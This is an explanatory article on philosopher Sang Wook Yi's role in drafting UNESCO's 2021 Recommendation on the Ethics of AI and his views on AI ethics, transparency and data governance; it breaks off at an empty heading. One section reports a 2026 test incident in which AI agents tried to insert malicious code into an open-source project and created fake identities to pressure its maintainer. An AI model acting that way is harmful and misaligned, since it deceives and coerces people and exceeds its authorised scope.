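# Sang Wook Yi and the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

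## Yi's career and how the Recommendation was drafted

Sang Wook Yi (이상욱) is a philosopher of science at Hanyang University in Seoul. In 2020 he was one of 24 experts whom UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, asked to draft an international text on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, adopted a revised version of their work on 23 November 2021 as the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation). It is not legally binding, and it sets out values and principles for AI, followed by many measures for governments to take in fields ranging from data policy to health.

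Yi has written about the Recommendation both as a drafter recalling how it came about and as a philosopher with his own view of what AI is and what rules for it can achieve. Most of his account is in three texts. The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies the social effects of technology, interviewed him for *Greatest benefit of AI is the human-machine collaboration* (2020), which appeared on 15 December, after the experts had finished their draft but before governments had negotiated over it. His guide to the Recommendation, a book in Korean from the Korean National Commission for UNESCO, came out after the adoption, but he had written most of it earlier, so it is a better source on the experts' work than on the governments' negotiations.

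The third text, *유네스코 「인공지능 윤리 권고」 이행을 위한 한국의 '준비도 평가'* (Yi, 2024), is a policy brief for the same commission, dated 9 August 2024. In it, Yi considers where South Korea stands on two assessments that UNESCO based on the Recommendation. He had presented an interim version that June to two discussants, one from Seoul Women's University and one from a state institute for information policy. The commission notes that an author's opinions may differ from its own.

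### From condensed matter to technology assessment

Yi took his doctorate at the London School of Economics with a thesis on physics, *How to model macroscopic worlds*. The school's repository dates it 2001, but Yi cites it as 2000. Yi (2001) asked how physicists learn about matter made of too many strongly interacting parts to follow individually. He divided their work into building models, exploring them and using them to understand the phenomena. Physicists build models with guidance from general theories such as statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the statistics of its particles. They explore a model by working out what it implies, both by itself and under further constraints, and Yi gave approximations their own role in this exploration. Once physicists understand a model well, it can, with a suitable interpretation, become their best representation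 of the phenomenon.

The thesis also contains an argument against reduction, the idea that one theory can be absorbed into a more fundamental one. Yi developed it in *Reduction of Thermodynamics*, a paper directed at the philosopher Lawrence Sklar. Sklar's *Physics and Chance* (1993) had defended a sophisticated version of the common view that thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, reduces to statistical mechanics. Sklar held that a successful reduction unifies the two theories and identifies the things described by one with things described by the other. Yi offered counterexamples to both requirements. In the preprint, Yi (2002) gave two cases to argue that thermodynamics is sometimes the more accurate theory and corrects statistical mechanics.

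One is the distinction between quantities that grow with the size of a system, such as volume, and quantities that do not, such as pressure. The other is the existence of phase transitions, such as boiling. In the standard equations of statistical mechanics, these transitions are perfectly sharp only when the number of particles goes to infinity, whereas in thermodynamics they are sharp from the start. Yi concluded that the two theories are better understood as alternative methods that sometimes work together and sometimes compete.

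Though none of this was about AI, it shows that Yi was used to the idea that people can understand a system well without tracing every part. Yi later takes a similar position on AI systems whose individual results nobody can fully explain. The texts were written twenty years apart, and their similarity doesn't prove that one led to the other.

Yi holds a tenured position in philosophy at Hanyang, with a joint appointment in artificial intelligence. In 2020 he directed the university's centre for the ethics, law and policy of science and technology, and from 2021 to 2023 he was president of the Korean Society for Philosophy of Science. His policy experience predates his work on AI. Since 2003 he has taken part in South Korea's technology assessments, which study the likely social effects of new technologies. The law requires the state to carry out these assessments, and the Korea Institute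 of Science and Technology Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) runs them. In its short biography, the Rathenau Instituut calls Yi a former "chairperson and committee member" of KISTEP. This wording is loose, and more probably refers to a committee for one of the assessments than to heading KISTEP.

In 2018 Yi joined the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a standing body that advises UNESCO. He was already a member when UNESCO turned to AI. COMEST did the groundwork for the Recommendation in a preliminary study on the ethics of AI, completed in 2019.

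### Between a declaration and a convention

UNESCO has three main kinds of text for setting international standards. A declaration proclaims principles and requires little follow-up. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation lies between them. States don't ratify it and no court enforces it, but UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit it to their competent authorities within a year and report on what they have done. The General Conference can adopt a recommendation by a simple majority, while a convention needs two thirds.

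In UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), the experts used the standard formula for such texts, asking member states to take appropriate steps, "including whatever legislative or other measures may be required", within each state's own constitutional practice. The adopted text keeps this formula but adds that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis". The addition has no legal effect, since a recommendation is voluntary anyway, but it suggests that some governments wanted the point spelled out.

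The drafters explained in the preamble of the same draft why a text that cannot compel anyone is still useful. They wrote that ethical principles are not necessarily legal norms but can shape them, and can guide conduct where the law is unclear or has not caught up with the technology. They addressed the document to states and hoped that companies, engineers and civil society would use it too.

### From the mandate to the adoption

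In November 2019, after receiving the COMEST study, the General Conference instructed UNESCO's director-general to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI and submit it at the next session, two years later. In March 2020 the director-general set up the Ad Hoc Expert Group (the expert group). It had 24 members, four from each of UNESCO's six regions, who served as individuals and did not represent their states.

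The pandemic kept the group from meeting in person. According to UNESCO's cover note, it worked online from the end of March to the beginning of May and finished a first version, dated 15 May 2020. This was already a full document, with a preamble that reviewed the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and of the G20, and initiatives from companies and professional bodies. The drafters argued that another text was needed partly because low- and middle-income countries had been "underrepresented in the AI ethics debate", so that local knowledge and cultural and ethical pluralism risked being neglected.

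UNESCO then consulted the public, governments and interested organisations in June and July 2020, including through regional meetings. Yi told the Rathenau Instituut he had heard at the Asia-Pacific meeting that Bangladesh, Singapore, the Philippines and Japan faced the same dilemma as South Korea. He said they all wanted their own AI industries and feared that strict rules would hold these industries back, but would also benefit from international rules against the unethical collection and use of data.

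Yi recalls in the 2024 brief that member states broadly agreed with the draft, including the idea that ethics should lead to concrete policy, but many objected that they lacked the administrative capacity or the money to do what it would require. Some said they could not even judge how to translate general principles into measures that would suit their own institutions and culture. UNESCO's later assessment of countries' readiness was a response to these complaints.

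The experts revised their text until the beginning of September 2020, and UNESCO then sent it to its member states. Japan's education ministry later posted a copy of UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Despite its title, this was the expert group's last draft, and was the first only for the governments. Government delegates negotiated the text online in April and June 2021, and the General Conference adopted the resulting version that November.

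The preamble's opening lines show some of what changed during drafting. In May 2020 they began with UNESCO's constitution, followed by the influence of AI on societies, ecosystems and the human mind. By September the experts had moved AI to the front and wrote of its "profound and dynamic impact". UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes the impacts as "positive and negative" and adds the environment to the list of things affected. It also attributes the influence on human thinking and decisions to the use of AI, rather than to AI itself as both of the experts' versions had done, which leaves more of the responsibility with people.

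### Inside the online sessions

Yi's guide is the main source for what happened among the 24 experts, and what follows relies on his account alone except where another document confirms it.

He reports that observers followed the sessions and sent in written comments, which the experts discussed the next day. The Rathenau Instituut, which was an observer for the Netherlands, similarly says that it could watch the proceedings and make substantive comments.

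When a question proved too hard to settle, the group postponed it with the phrase "Let's park this". The group had five or six weeks to write the first version and worked online with members on every inhabited continent, so postponing disputes let the drafting continue. It also meant that a clause could enter the draft before the group had agreed on the idea behind it, which is relevant when reading the document's more loosely defined terms.

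Yi recalls that UNESCO's own departments also pressed their concerns on the drafters. The finished Recommendation has separate chapters on culture, on education and research, and on communication and information, which are the fields in which those departments work. This is consistent with Yi's account but is weak evidence for it, because the fields would probably have been covered anyway. They are part of UNESCO's mandate, and the experts had singled them out in May 2020 with reference to the COMEST study.

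Yi says a more definite influence came from Gabriela Ramos, a former senior OECD official who became UNESCO's assistant director-general for the social and human sciences in 2020. She pushed for attention to gender and for policies that governments could carry out. Both aims influenced the adopted text, which has a separate chapter on gender and gives far more space to policy than to values and principles.

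Some members of the expert group dissented on particular points and agreed to the draft on condition that the minutes recorded their objections. All 24 members could therefore let the draft go forward by consensus, even though some thought parts of it were wrong. Their disagreements ranged from the meaning of human-centred AI to the control of data.

The guide is a firsthand account, and Yi wrote most of it close to the time of the events, but he was also a party to the disputes. UNESCO's cover note confirms the dates and the online format but does not cover who pressed whom, so the guide's account of Ramos, the departments and the dissenters is one participant's recollection.

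### The text that member states adopted

The Recommendation proceeds from the general to the particular. After the preamble and sections on its scope and aims come four values:

- human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity;
- the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems;
- diversity and inclusiveness;
- life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies.

The list is shorter than the one the experts began with. In May 2020 they treated human dignity and human rights as separate values and also counted trustworthiness as a value. The adopted text no longer lists trustworthiness, the central term of the European Union's 2019 guidelines, as a value.

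Ten principles follow. They are meant to turn the values into something closer to instructions for those who make, run or regulate AI systems:

- proportionality and the avoidance of harm;
- safety and security;
- fairness and non-discrimination;
- sustainability;
- privacy and data protection;
- human oversight and determination;
- transparency and explainability;
- responsibility and accountability;
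- awareness and literacy;
- governance that involves all the interested parties and adapts to circumstances.

Yi values the Recommendation mainly for its breadth. He calls it the most comprehensive international document on AI ethics up to 2021 and describes the earlier European Union and OECD texts as closer to declarations of principle. He notes that it covers the whole life cycle of an AI system, from research to disposal, and uses the broad term "AI actor" for everyone with an active part in that cycle. He thinks the term was left out of other documents because it was vague. This gives UNESCO too much credit, because the OECD's 2019 recommendation already defined both the AI system life cycle and AI actors, and the wording that the UNESCO experts chose in May 2020 is very close to the OECD's. Better evidence of the Recommendation's breadth is its policy chapters and its values, which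 include diversity and the flourishing of ecosystems, both less common in such documents.

The eleven policy areas are ethical impact assessment, governance and stewardship, data policy, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being. Yi emphasises education most. He writes that discussion in 2021 centred on building unbiased and trustworthy AI, and that ethics training was seen as mainly for developers. The Recommendation extended it to users, policymakers and officials, which he concedes could have looked somewhat grandiose at the time. A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its fluent false answers gave ordinary users a practical reason to learn what such a system can and cannot do.

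## What Yi means by AI ethics and by "unfamiliar" AI

Yi writes in the guide that Korean readers take the word for ethics, 윤리 (*yulli*), to mean personal right and wrong. Ethics training for everyone who uses AI could therefore sound to many Koreans like lessons in good behaviour. Yi explains that in the international debate, AI ethics means weighing several social values through institutions, which brings it close to policy-making.

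### Values that conflict

Yi's examples come from stem-cell research and from the scandal around Hwang Woo-suk, a scientist at Seoul National University. In 2004 and 2005 Hwang reported that his team had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. Investigators at his university then found that the team had fabricated the results. Fabricating results was unethical in the everyday Korean sense, since it broke a rule that nobody disputes. But honest, careful people disagree about whether a country should allow research that destroys human embryos. Some give most weight to patients who might benefit, others to the embryo or to the women who provide the eggs. A law on embryo research therefore has to specify which embryos scientists may use, with whose consent and under whose supervision.

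Yi concludes from this plurality of values that AI ethics has to work by compromise. Hospitals that pool patients' records may get better diagnostic software, but the patients lose some privacy. If health and privacy both matter and no ranking of them convinces everyone, a philosopher can't work out one correct rule for the government to adopt. The people affected have to reach an arrangement they can accept, and an institution has to maintain it and change it when it works badly. But nobody should compromise with a scientist who fakes data, and the Recommendation itself rules out some uses of AI, such as social scoring.

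Yi is right about the international usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* includes privacy, automated decisions, employment and the impact on society among the main debates. His claim about Korean readers is harder to check, but Korean specialists and officials now use the broad sense too. Hong's (2024) paper on teaching AI dilemmas in philosophy classes, *인공지능 딜레마 철학교육에서 다루기*, starts from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's view that AI ethics concerns changes in society and the economy as well as in individual lives. In August 2026 the South Korean government published AI ethics principles whose preface covers payment for the data and creative works used to train AI, changes in employment, disinformation and the burden on future generations.

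A broad concept of ethics can be criticized as vague. Park (2023), in *수학적 추상화가 유발하는 인공지능 오작동*, a paper on AI malfunctions, cites the researcher Luke Munn's complaint that AI ethics sets vague goals, ignores the industry's interests and lacks the technical expertise to affect real systems. Yi's approach partly answers the complaint about industry, because a compromise between interests has to include companies' interests. It does less to address vagueness, since negotiators often agree on a phrase because each can read it differently.

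Yi had already taken a similar approach to a more abstract question in *Possibility of AI as Moral Agent, Easy and Difficult Problem* (2019), when he asked whether AI can count as a moral agent, something that can itself act rightly or wrongly. Using self-driving cars as his case, he separated easy problems from difficult ones. He argued that people could solve the easy problems by extending ethical and legal ideas they already accept, much as they had developed the concept of the legal person, which lets the law treat a company as having rights and duties. He expected answers to the difficult problems to build up as people solved many easy ones. Critics might object that the two kinds of problem are too entangled for this to work. Yi replied that such critics treat a solution as coming all at once from a principle, whereas he thought people construct it socially over time.

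*Can Artificial Intelligence Be a Member of the Moral Community?* does argue from principle, defending the Kantian answer that AI can't belong to the moral community because it lacks the rational capacity to follow or break moral norms. Its other argument, that moral norms also require effective social sanctions, is more awkward for Yi. A court can fine a company because the company has money and its owners don't want to lose it, but it is unclear what would make a sanction effective against software.

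### From Paley's watch to the chatbot

People already treat AI as if it were a person, whatever its legal status. Yi calls it "unfamiliar AI" (낯선 인공지능), a phrase he had used in the title of a 2018 book chapter. The phrase refers to AI that produces intelligent-looking results without the intentions or awareness a human would have.

His argument starts with the theologian William Paley, who in 1802 imagined finding a watch on a heath. Its parts work together so well to tell the time that the finder would infer a watchmaker. Paley thought living things, which seem even better fitted to their purposes, were evidence of God in the same way. Charles Darwin explained instead that organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring, and over many generations this process can produce an eye that nobody planned. So a thing can look designed even though no mind intended it.

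Yi applies this to AI. Software generated *The Next Rembrandt*, a portrait from 2016, from an analysis of Rembrandt's paintings, and a 3D printer built up the surface. The portrait looks as if a painter made it with a sitter in front of him, but there was no sitter, and on Yi's account nothing in the software wanted to portray anyone. The mistake is easier to make with a chatbot, because its replies resemble those of a friend and a user may come to think of it as one. Yi's harshest example is a personnel system that sends an employee sympathetic messages and then dismisses that employee. From a human manager, this would suggest either hypocrisy or regret, but neither word fits a system that never felt the sympathy.

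The comparison with Darwin shows that an intelligent-looking result doesn't prove there is a mind behind it. But it doesn't show that there is no mind, so Yi needs a separate reason to think that AI lacks intentions and awareness. Unlike Darwin's organisms, AI also has designers. People chose to make a portrait and selected the paintings for the software to analyse. Yi denies that the machine itself means what its output seems to mean.

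His practical conclusion is more secure. He warns that people deceive themselves about AI and then hand over judgements they should keep. Ahn and Sung (2021), in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on AI's Ethical Responsibility*, found some evidence for the self-deception in a survey of adults in their twenties to fifties. The more humanlike people considered AI, the more ethical responsibility they ascribed to it, and how much free will they attributed to it explained the whole effect. However, the survey measured beliefs, and people who hold such beliefs may still make decisions themselves. The Korean government's 2026 principles also mention excessive dependence on AI and weaker human autonomy as concerns.

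Lee Kyoung Jun, a professor of business at Kyung Hee University in Seoul, was more optimistic in his 2020 talk *Human-AI Mixed Initiative*, arguing that the mystery disappears once people understand the mechanism. He recalled seeing an Apple II computer in 1982 and believing that there was a person inside, because he didn't know what a computer was. Understanding the mechanism corrects that mistake, but someone can know that a chatbot has nobody inside and still feel that it cares.

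### Whether AI can deceive

Yi also claims that AI cannot deceive, and that people deceive themselves instead. An incident in July 2026 makes the claim hard to maintain as it stands.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running cybersecurity exercises with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks largely on their own. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it tests them with open internet access and some safety filters off to see what they can do. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that seven models made 122 attempts at the exercises, and that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs.

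*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in some of these, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. According to Dunton, AISI called the agents' behaviour "novel and potentially deceptive". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, attributes the fake identities to an agent from the American company Anthropic and adds that no human had instructed it to create them. The Anthropic model was Claude Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

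Whether this refutes Yi depends on how deception is defined. In the behavioural sense, it means sending false signals because someone else's false belief would help achieve a goal. The fake accounts fit this definition, since they could pressure the maintainer only if the maintainer believed they were real people. Deception can also mean consciously intending to mislead. The incident doesn't settle whether that happened, because a record of what a model did can't show whether it was aware of doing it.

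Yi's starting point in Darwin allows for deceptive behaviour without a conscious deceiver. Some orchids look and smell so much like female wasps that males try to mate with them and carry off the pollen. Natural selection produced this trick without any orchid intending it. Mythos 5 is a more troubling case because, unlike an orchid, which can't change its lure, the model came up with the accounts to get past a particular obstacle.

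The incident gives no evidence that AI means to deceive as a person does, so Yi's claim may still hold about consciousness, but it is false about behaviour, which is what the target has to deal with. Teaching people about AI also has limits. A user who learns how chatbots work may stop taking one for a friend, but the same lesson would have helped the maintainer little, because the danger came from not knowing that AI was behind the accounts.

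### The human systems around AI

Yi thinks that people who fear AI harming humanity on its own overlook the human systems around it. Shortly before the drafting began, he argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2020) that practical risk, meaning harm that AI already causes or is likely to cause in the near future, deserves more attention than existential risk, the danger from a possible superintelligence. He wrote that the response must start at once, whether or not AI was improving exponentially, and that it should both respect existing values such as justice and redefine human values more inclusively.

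Regarding AI as unfamiliar doesn't by itself support this order of priorities. Yudkowsky (2006) opened *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* with a similar warning, that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. That warning introduced an argument about global catastrophe.

The incidents of 2026 support Yi on how AI got the opportunity to do harm, since better arrangements among people would have prevented much of what happened. AISI's staff had chosen to allow open internet access and have the filters disabled. In other cases, which Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. It was also running without the released models' cybersecurity safeguards.

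But no one at AISI wanted the maintainer attacked. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) quotes the institute's view that harm can arise without deliberate misuse, when agents "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope". Anyone who looks only for human misuse will miss such cases. AISI responded by changing its evaluation protocols, and this kind of change to the human system is the remedy that follows from Yi's view. The failed attacks are weak evidence for a threat to humanity, and AISI asked for "caution and nuance" in interpreting them. But they do make agents exceeding their instructions a practical risk by Yi's own definition.

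### Teenagers awake after midnight

In a 2020 interview with the Rathenau Instituut, Yi said his biggest concern was that Korean engineers and officials too often treat social problems as optimisation problems. The government hoped that AI would help care for the elderly, prevent crime and improve public safety. Optimising means picking a quantity and searching for the actions that maximise or minimise it. AI can be very good at the search, but people first have to pick the quantity, and Yi regards that as a political and social choice when the problem is a social one.

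He gave the example of a research project on teenage delinquency that the government had recently started. The researchers collected data on how teenagers ate, slept and exercised and on where they spent their time. They put the data into an AI system and asked what would lower delinquency. One option they worked on was to minimise the hours teenagers were awake after midnight.

The target had thus changed from reducing delinquency to reducing late nights. Engineers made this choice, and according to Yi they based it on the common-sense notion that teenagers who stay up past midnight are more likely to break the law and develop bad habits. He accepted this as a possible hypothesis but said that it needed good social research. Even a strong correlation would not be enough, because trouble at home might both keep some teenagers up late and lead them into delinquency. Sending them to bed earlier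 would then improve the figure in the model without reducing delinquency. Even if late nights were a cause, the government would still have to decide whether it may interfere in the evenings of all teenagers to prevent offences by a few.

Nobody applied the results. The story rests on Yi's account, and he didn't name the project.

Yi does not object to optimisation where the goal is clear. He expects self-driving cars to respond faster and more objectively than human drivers. But he worries that such successes will lead people to assume that AI can solve every difficult problem, and he called the idea of using it to mitigate social conflicts "scary and rather crazy". The parties to a social conflict often disagree about the goal, which an engineer has to set before optimisation can begin.

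Yi said that none of the other 23 experts in the UNESCO group made it a real priority to broaden engineers' technical mindset. He said they recognised its tension with social issues but didn't seem to have examples from their own countries, and he thought the mindset might be slightly characteristic of South Korea. This is one member's impression, and his colleagues may have shared more of his concern than he noticed and discussed it under other headings, such as human oversight.

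### Human bias and collaboration

In the same interview, Yi asked for less emphasis on the biases of AI systems, and added that people could misunderstand him. He wasn't denying the problem. Eleven months earlier, in his paper on existential risk, he had used bias as a leading example of practical risk and traced it to two sources. Training data can be statistically skewed, or it can be representative and still contain biases a society accumulated over its history.

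This second source helps to explain Yi's remark to the Rathenau Instituut that AI can teach people about their own biases. If a company trains a model on accurate records of whom it promoted, and the model then favours men, the company learns something about its past decisions. Yi stressed that people can be very biased without intending it. He recalled that the writer Malcolm Gladwell, an opponent of racism, had shown a stronger skin response to black people than to white people in an experiment. Yi may have misremembered the method, since the test Gladwell describes in *Blink* (2005) measured how fast he sorted faces and words. That test would support Yi's point equally well.

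However, a model reveals a bias only to someone who checks for it. If the managers treat its recommendations as neutral, the women it passes over are no better off than before and may find the decision harder to challenge.

Yi's last point in the interview was that people can get the greatest benefits of AI only through successful collaboration between humans and machines. He gave no example, so this is more a statement of priorities than a finding. Lee objects to calling the use of AI collaboration. He argues that people don't talk about working with a washing machine or a refrigerator, and that designers should likewise build AI systems that suit people, who then only need to learn how to use them. His objection fits well with Yi's own idea of unfamiliar AI, because calling software a collaborator encourages people to credit it with intentions. But unlike a washing machine, an AI system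 can recommend whom to dismiss, and a manager who receives such a recommendation has to be able to tell when it is wrong and needs the authority to overrule it.

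## What the drafters disagreed about, and where Yi stood

Comparing successive versions of the Recommendation provides a partial check on what Yi's guide reports about the experts' disputes. It shows which wording lasted, but not who asked for it.

### Defining AI

According to Yi, the drafters disagreed about whether to define AI with technical precision or in words the public could understand. A precise definition lets a regulator tell which software the rules cover, but it goes out of date as methods change and means little to most officials. A plain definition lasts longer but leaves it unclear what the rules cover.

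The experts combined the two. In UNESCO's May 2020 draft, they declined to give a single definition of AI because it would have to change with the technology. They described AI systems as technological systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", then listed methods such as machine learning and planning. UNESCO's adopted text has the same structure. The word "resembles" fits Yi's idea of unfamiliar AI, since it doesn't imply that the system has a mind.

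Government delegates later corrected the technical part. The experts had listed robotics and the internet of things as methods of AI, alongside machine learning. The adopted text instead describes them as technologies in which people can use AI systems. The delegates also replaced the "behaviour" of algorithms or AI systems with their "functioning" in three clauses, which makes software sound less like an agent.

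Yi explains that the term "AI system" was preferred to "AI" because ethics has to cover the data, people and institutions around the software, from design to disposal. The same diagnostic program can be safe in a hospital where staff check its results and dangerous in one where they don't. The Recommendation defines AI systems more narrowly, as "information-processing technologies", and brings in people and institutions through the terms "life cycle" and "AI actor". Between May and September 2020 the experts extended the life cycle to include trade and financing, so an investor can count as an AI actor.

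### Human-centred AI

The demand for human-centred AI can mean that AI should serve human dignity and rights or, more strongly, that humans must be able to understand and intervene in every step. Yi recalls that some technologists and philosophers in the group wanted to leave room for AI to have a moral or institutional status of its own, and that the lawyers opposed this. He doesn't place himself in either camp.

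The lawyers' view on legal status prevailed from the start. In the May 2020 draft, the experts wrote that responsibility must always lie with a natural or legal person and that states should not give AI systems legal personality. Both rules are in the adopted text. A likely reason is that a company could otherwise shift its liability to software that owns nothing. No version of the Recommendation takes a position on whether an AI system could ever matter morally.

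Successive drafts gave humans steadily more control over AI systems. In May 2020 the experts wrote that humans would sometimes "have to share control" with AI systems for reasons of efficacy. In UNESCO's September 2020 draft humans would "have to rely on" them, and in the adopted text humans "choose to rely on" them. The governments also extended the requirement for a final human decision from matters of life and death to anything irreversible or hard to reverse.

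### Yi's case for semi-transparent systems

Yi accepts that AI should serve people but denies that this always requires full transparency and constant human intervention. His argument concerns what he calls semi-transparent systems, which people understand in general although nobody can fully trace an individual result to its causes. For example, engineers who build a neural network to read X-rays know how they trained it and how often it is right, but they can't say exactly why it marked a particular shadow as a tumour.

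Suppose this network misses fewer tumours than any system whose reasoning a doctor can follow. A hospital that insists on full transparency must use the worse system, and some patients will die of cancers the network would have found. Yi concludes that in fields such as medicine, a semi-transparent system may be ethically preferable because it works better. Constant intervention can do similar harm if doctors who overrule the system are wrong more often than it is.

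Medicine has long accepted something like this. Doctors prescribed aspirin on good evidence that it relieved pain for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works.

The argument holds only if the less transparent system is better. In the May 2020 draft, the experts assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability until full explainability became technically possible. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this trade-off is often a myth, and that for many high-stakes decisions based on structured records, a model people can read does about as well. The experts' assumption is safer for images, where neural networks far outperform simple models. Even so, a hospital would have to compare the systems before giving up transparency.

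Accountability is a harder problem for Yi. When nobody can find the cause of an error, the manufacturer, the hospital and the doctor can each blame another. The person affected also needs grounds to contest the decision. Someone refused a disability benefit gains little from learning that the system is right 95% of the time if she can't find out what counted against her. The governments strengthened the adopted text on this point, adding that a lack of transparency may infringe the right to a fair trial and an effective remedy. They also wrote that people should have access to the reasons for decisions affecting their rights, and be able to take their case to a member of staff with the power to correct the decision.

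Yi replies that trade-offs of this kind need a public decision. This is a good answer to the worry that engineers or companies will choose for everyone else, but it does less for the woman refused her benefit, who still needs a remedy even if parliament approved the system after a thorough debate. A majority may also be willing to give up protections it rarely needs.

His position is therefore stronger for diagnosis than for courts or benefits offices. A biopsy can confirm a tumour whatever led the network to flag it, but no such test can show that a sentence was just, and a court also owes the defendant its reasons. Yet the governments left especially little room for Yi's argument in medicine. The experts had asked in September 2020 that humans make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, and the governments inserted the word "always". A semi-transparent system can still advise a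 doctor, but the doctor may have little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

The governments also removed the experts' language of trade-offs. The experts' September 2020 draft had called trade-offs between values "inevitable" but asked people to make them "without compromising other principles or values", which is close to a contradiction. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June, shows that delegates had replaced this language by the second session of their negotiations. They wrote that there "may be tensions" and added a legal test requiring any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The new wording is less direct about conflict, but it limits what a public decision may trade away, which Yi's reply did not.

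### Harmony

The May 2020 draft included "living in harmony" among its values, and according to Yi it had African support. The experts explained that each person is part of something larger, "which is diminished when others are diminished in any way". This is close to Archbishop Desmond Tutu's description of *ubuntu*, a southern African idea that a person is a person through other people. The drafters had complained in the preamble that the region was absent from the debate, and this value gave the document an ethical idea from there.

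Yi reports that Germany objected because of its history of totalitarianism. The Nazis had persecuted people in the name of a united national community, and any government can use harmony as a reason to silence those who disturb it. In the 2000s, for example, China's leaders made a "harmonious society" an official goal, and Chinese internet users began calling censorship "harmonising".

The experts kept the word "harmony" in September 2020, when they renamed the value "living in harmony and peace". They also added that relations between people should tend "towards consensus", which was unlikely to reassure anyone worried about enforced agreement. Yi predicted in his guide that "harmony" might disappear, and it did. The value in the adopted text is "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

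Besides changing the value's name, the delegates removed "consensus" and a reference to "humankind as a collective", and they added freedom and autonomous decision-making to the things that AI should not undermine. These changes fit the German objection, although the documents don't show which government proposed them. Much of the idea that Africans had supported remained. People still belong to a greater whole, which now "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive". The value is hard to apply in either version, because an auditor couldn't check a company for what the text calls an "uncalculated bond of solidarity".

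Yi also connects the dispute with a safeguard for human rights. He apparently means the final clause, which bars anyone from reading the Recommendation as approval for acts contrary to human rights. That clause was already in the May 2020 draft. UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics ends with a similar one, so the experts might well have included it even without the dispute over harmony.

### Data sovereignty

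Supporters of data sovereignty wanted states to control the data produced by their people or on their territory, so that they could refuse access or set conditions, such as payment or local use of the product. Without that control, a foreign company could collect medical scans in a poor country, train diagnostic software on them and sell the software back to that country's hospitals.

Yi saw the case for data sovereignty for poorer states but warned that dictatorships could misuse the concept. A government that can require companies to keep data within its borders may protect its citizens from foreign exploitation, but it may also find it easier to read their messages. Both rely on the same power, so the definition of data sovereignty can't distinguish protection from surveillance.

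The May 2020 draft didn't use the term data sovereignty, and the experts proposed a "Commons approach" to data instead. In the September 2020 draft, data sovereignty meant that states, complying with international law, regulate data "generated within or passing through their territories", with respect for privacy and other human rights. The experts kept the commons proposal, but only "where appropriate".

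The governments deleted the term "data sovereignty" but kept the state's power over data. In September the experts had written that sovereignty "should" be respected in the use of data, and the governments changed this to "national sovereignty" and "must". Elsewhere, they moved control away from the state. The experts had wanted oversight of personal data to respect data sovereignty, whereas the governments wanted it to keep "individuals in control of their personal data". They also added respect for Indigenous Peoples' self-governance of their data, which a people can claim against its own state. These changes partly meet Yi's concern, but a dictatorship can cite the sovereignty clause and ignore the clauses on privacy.

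Another way to help poorer countries is benefit sharing, in which those who profit from data return part of the gain to those who supplied it. Yi preferred to treat data as a public good with trusted governance. There is a reasonable economic case for this. One person's scan is worth little until someone combines it with thousands of others, so each contributor's share of the profit is hard to determine. Many researchers can also use the same data without using it up.

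But open access doesn't make countries equal. A company with large data centres can do far more with a shared collection than a university without them, so a commons could make extraction easier. Benefit sharing is at least meant to send something back. Yi's proposal also needs a trustworthy institution to decide who may use the data and for what. Dictatorships lack one, which was why he distrusted data sovereignty. The proposal would be more convincing if it included an independent body, perhaps an international one, and help for poorer countries to use what they contribute.

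### "Must" or "should"

Yi recalls that many African states wanted the Recommendation to use "must", while the United Kingdom wanted it to have as little force as possible. Even in a text without legal force, "must" makes it harder for a government to present inaction as a reasonable option, and campaigners can quote it.

According to Yi, the drafters compromised on adaptive governance, in which states adjust rules to local conditions and revise them as the technology and its effects become clearer. The idea was in the May 2020 draft, where the experts described measures ranging from self-regulation and certification to national laws and, where necessary, international instruments. One state could begin with voluntary certification while another passed laws, and both would be following the Recommendation.

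The experts hardened the text between the May and September 2020 drafts, increasing the uses of "must" from four to 16. Near the end of the September draft, they wrote that states and everyone else concerned "must" respect, promote and protect its ethical principles. They also asked states to develop and implement an international legal framework for cooperation on AI, where in May they had asked states only to consider one.

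The adopted text has 16 uses of "must" too, but the governments removed six of the earlier ones and added six. They changed "must" to "should" in the general duty to respect the principles and in the provisions on open standards and diversity in monitoring. The new uses are more specific. For example, states must ensure that nobody violates the rights and safety of girls and women at any stage of an AI system's life, and data that pupils provide while learning with AI must not be misused. The governments also dropped the international legal framework and a planned index comparing countries, but added advice against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which neither of the experts' drafts contained. Overall, they weakened the general commitments and strengthened several particular ones, a pattern that a simple contest between a strong African text and a weak British one would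 not have produced.

### Why Yi wanted self-regulation first

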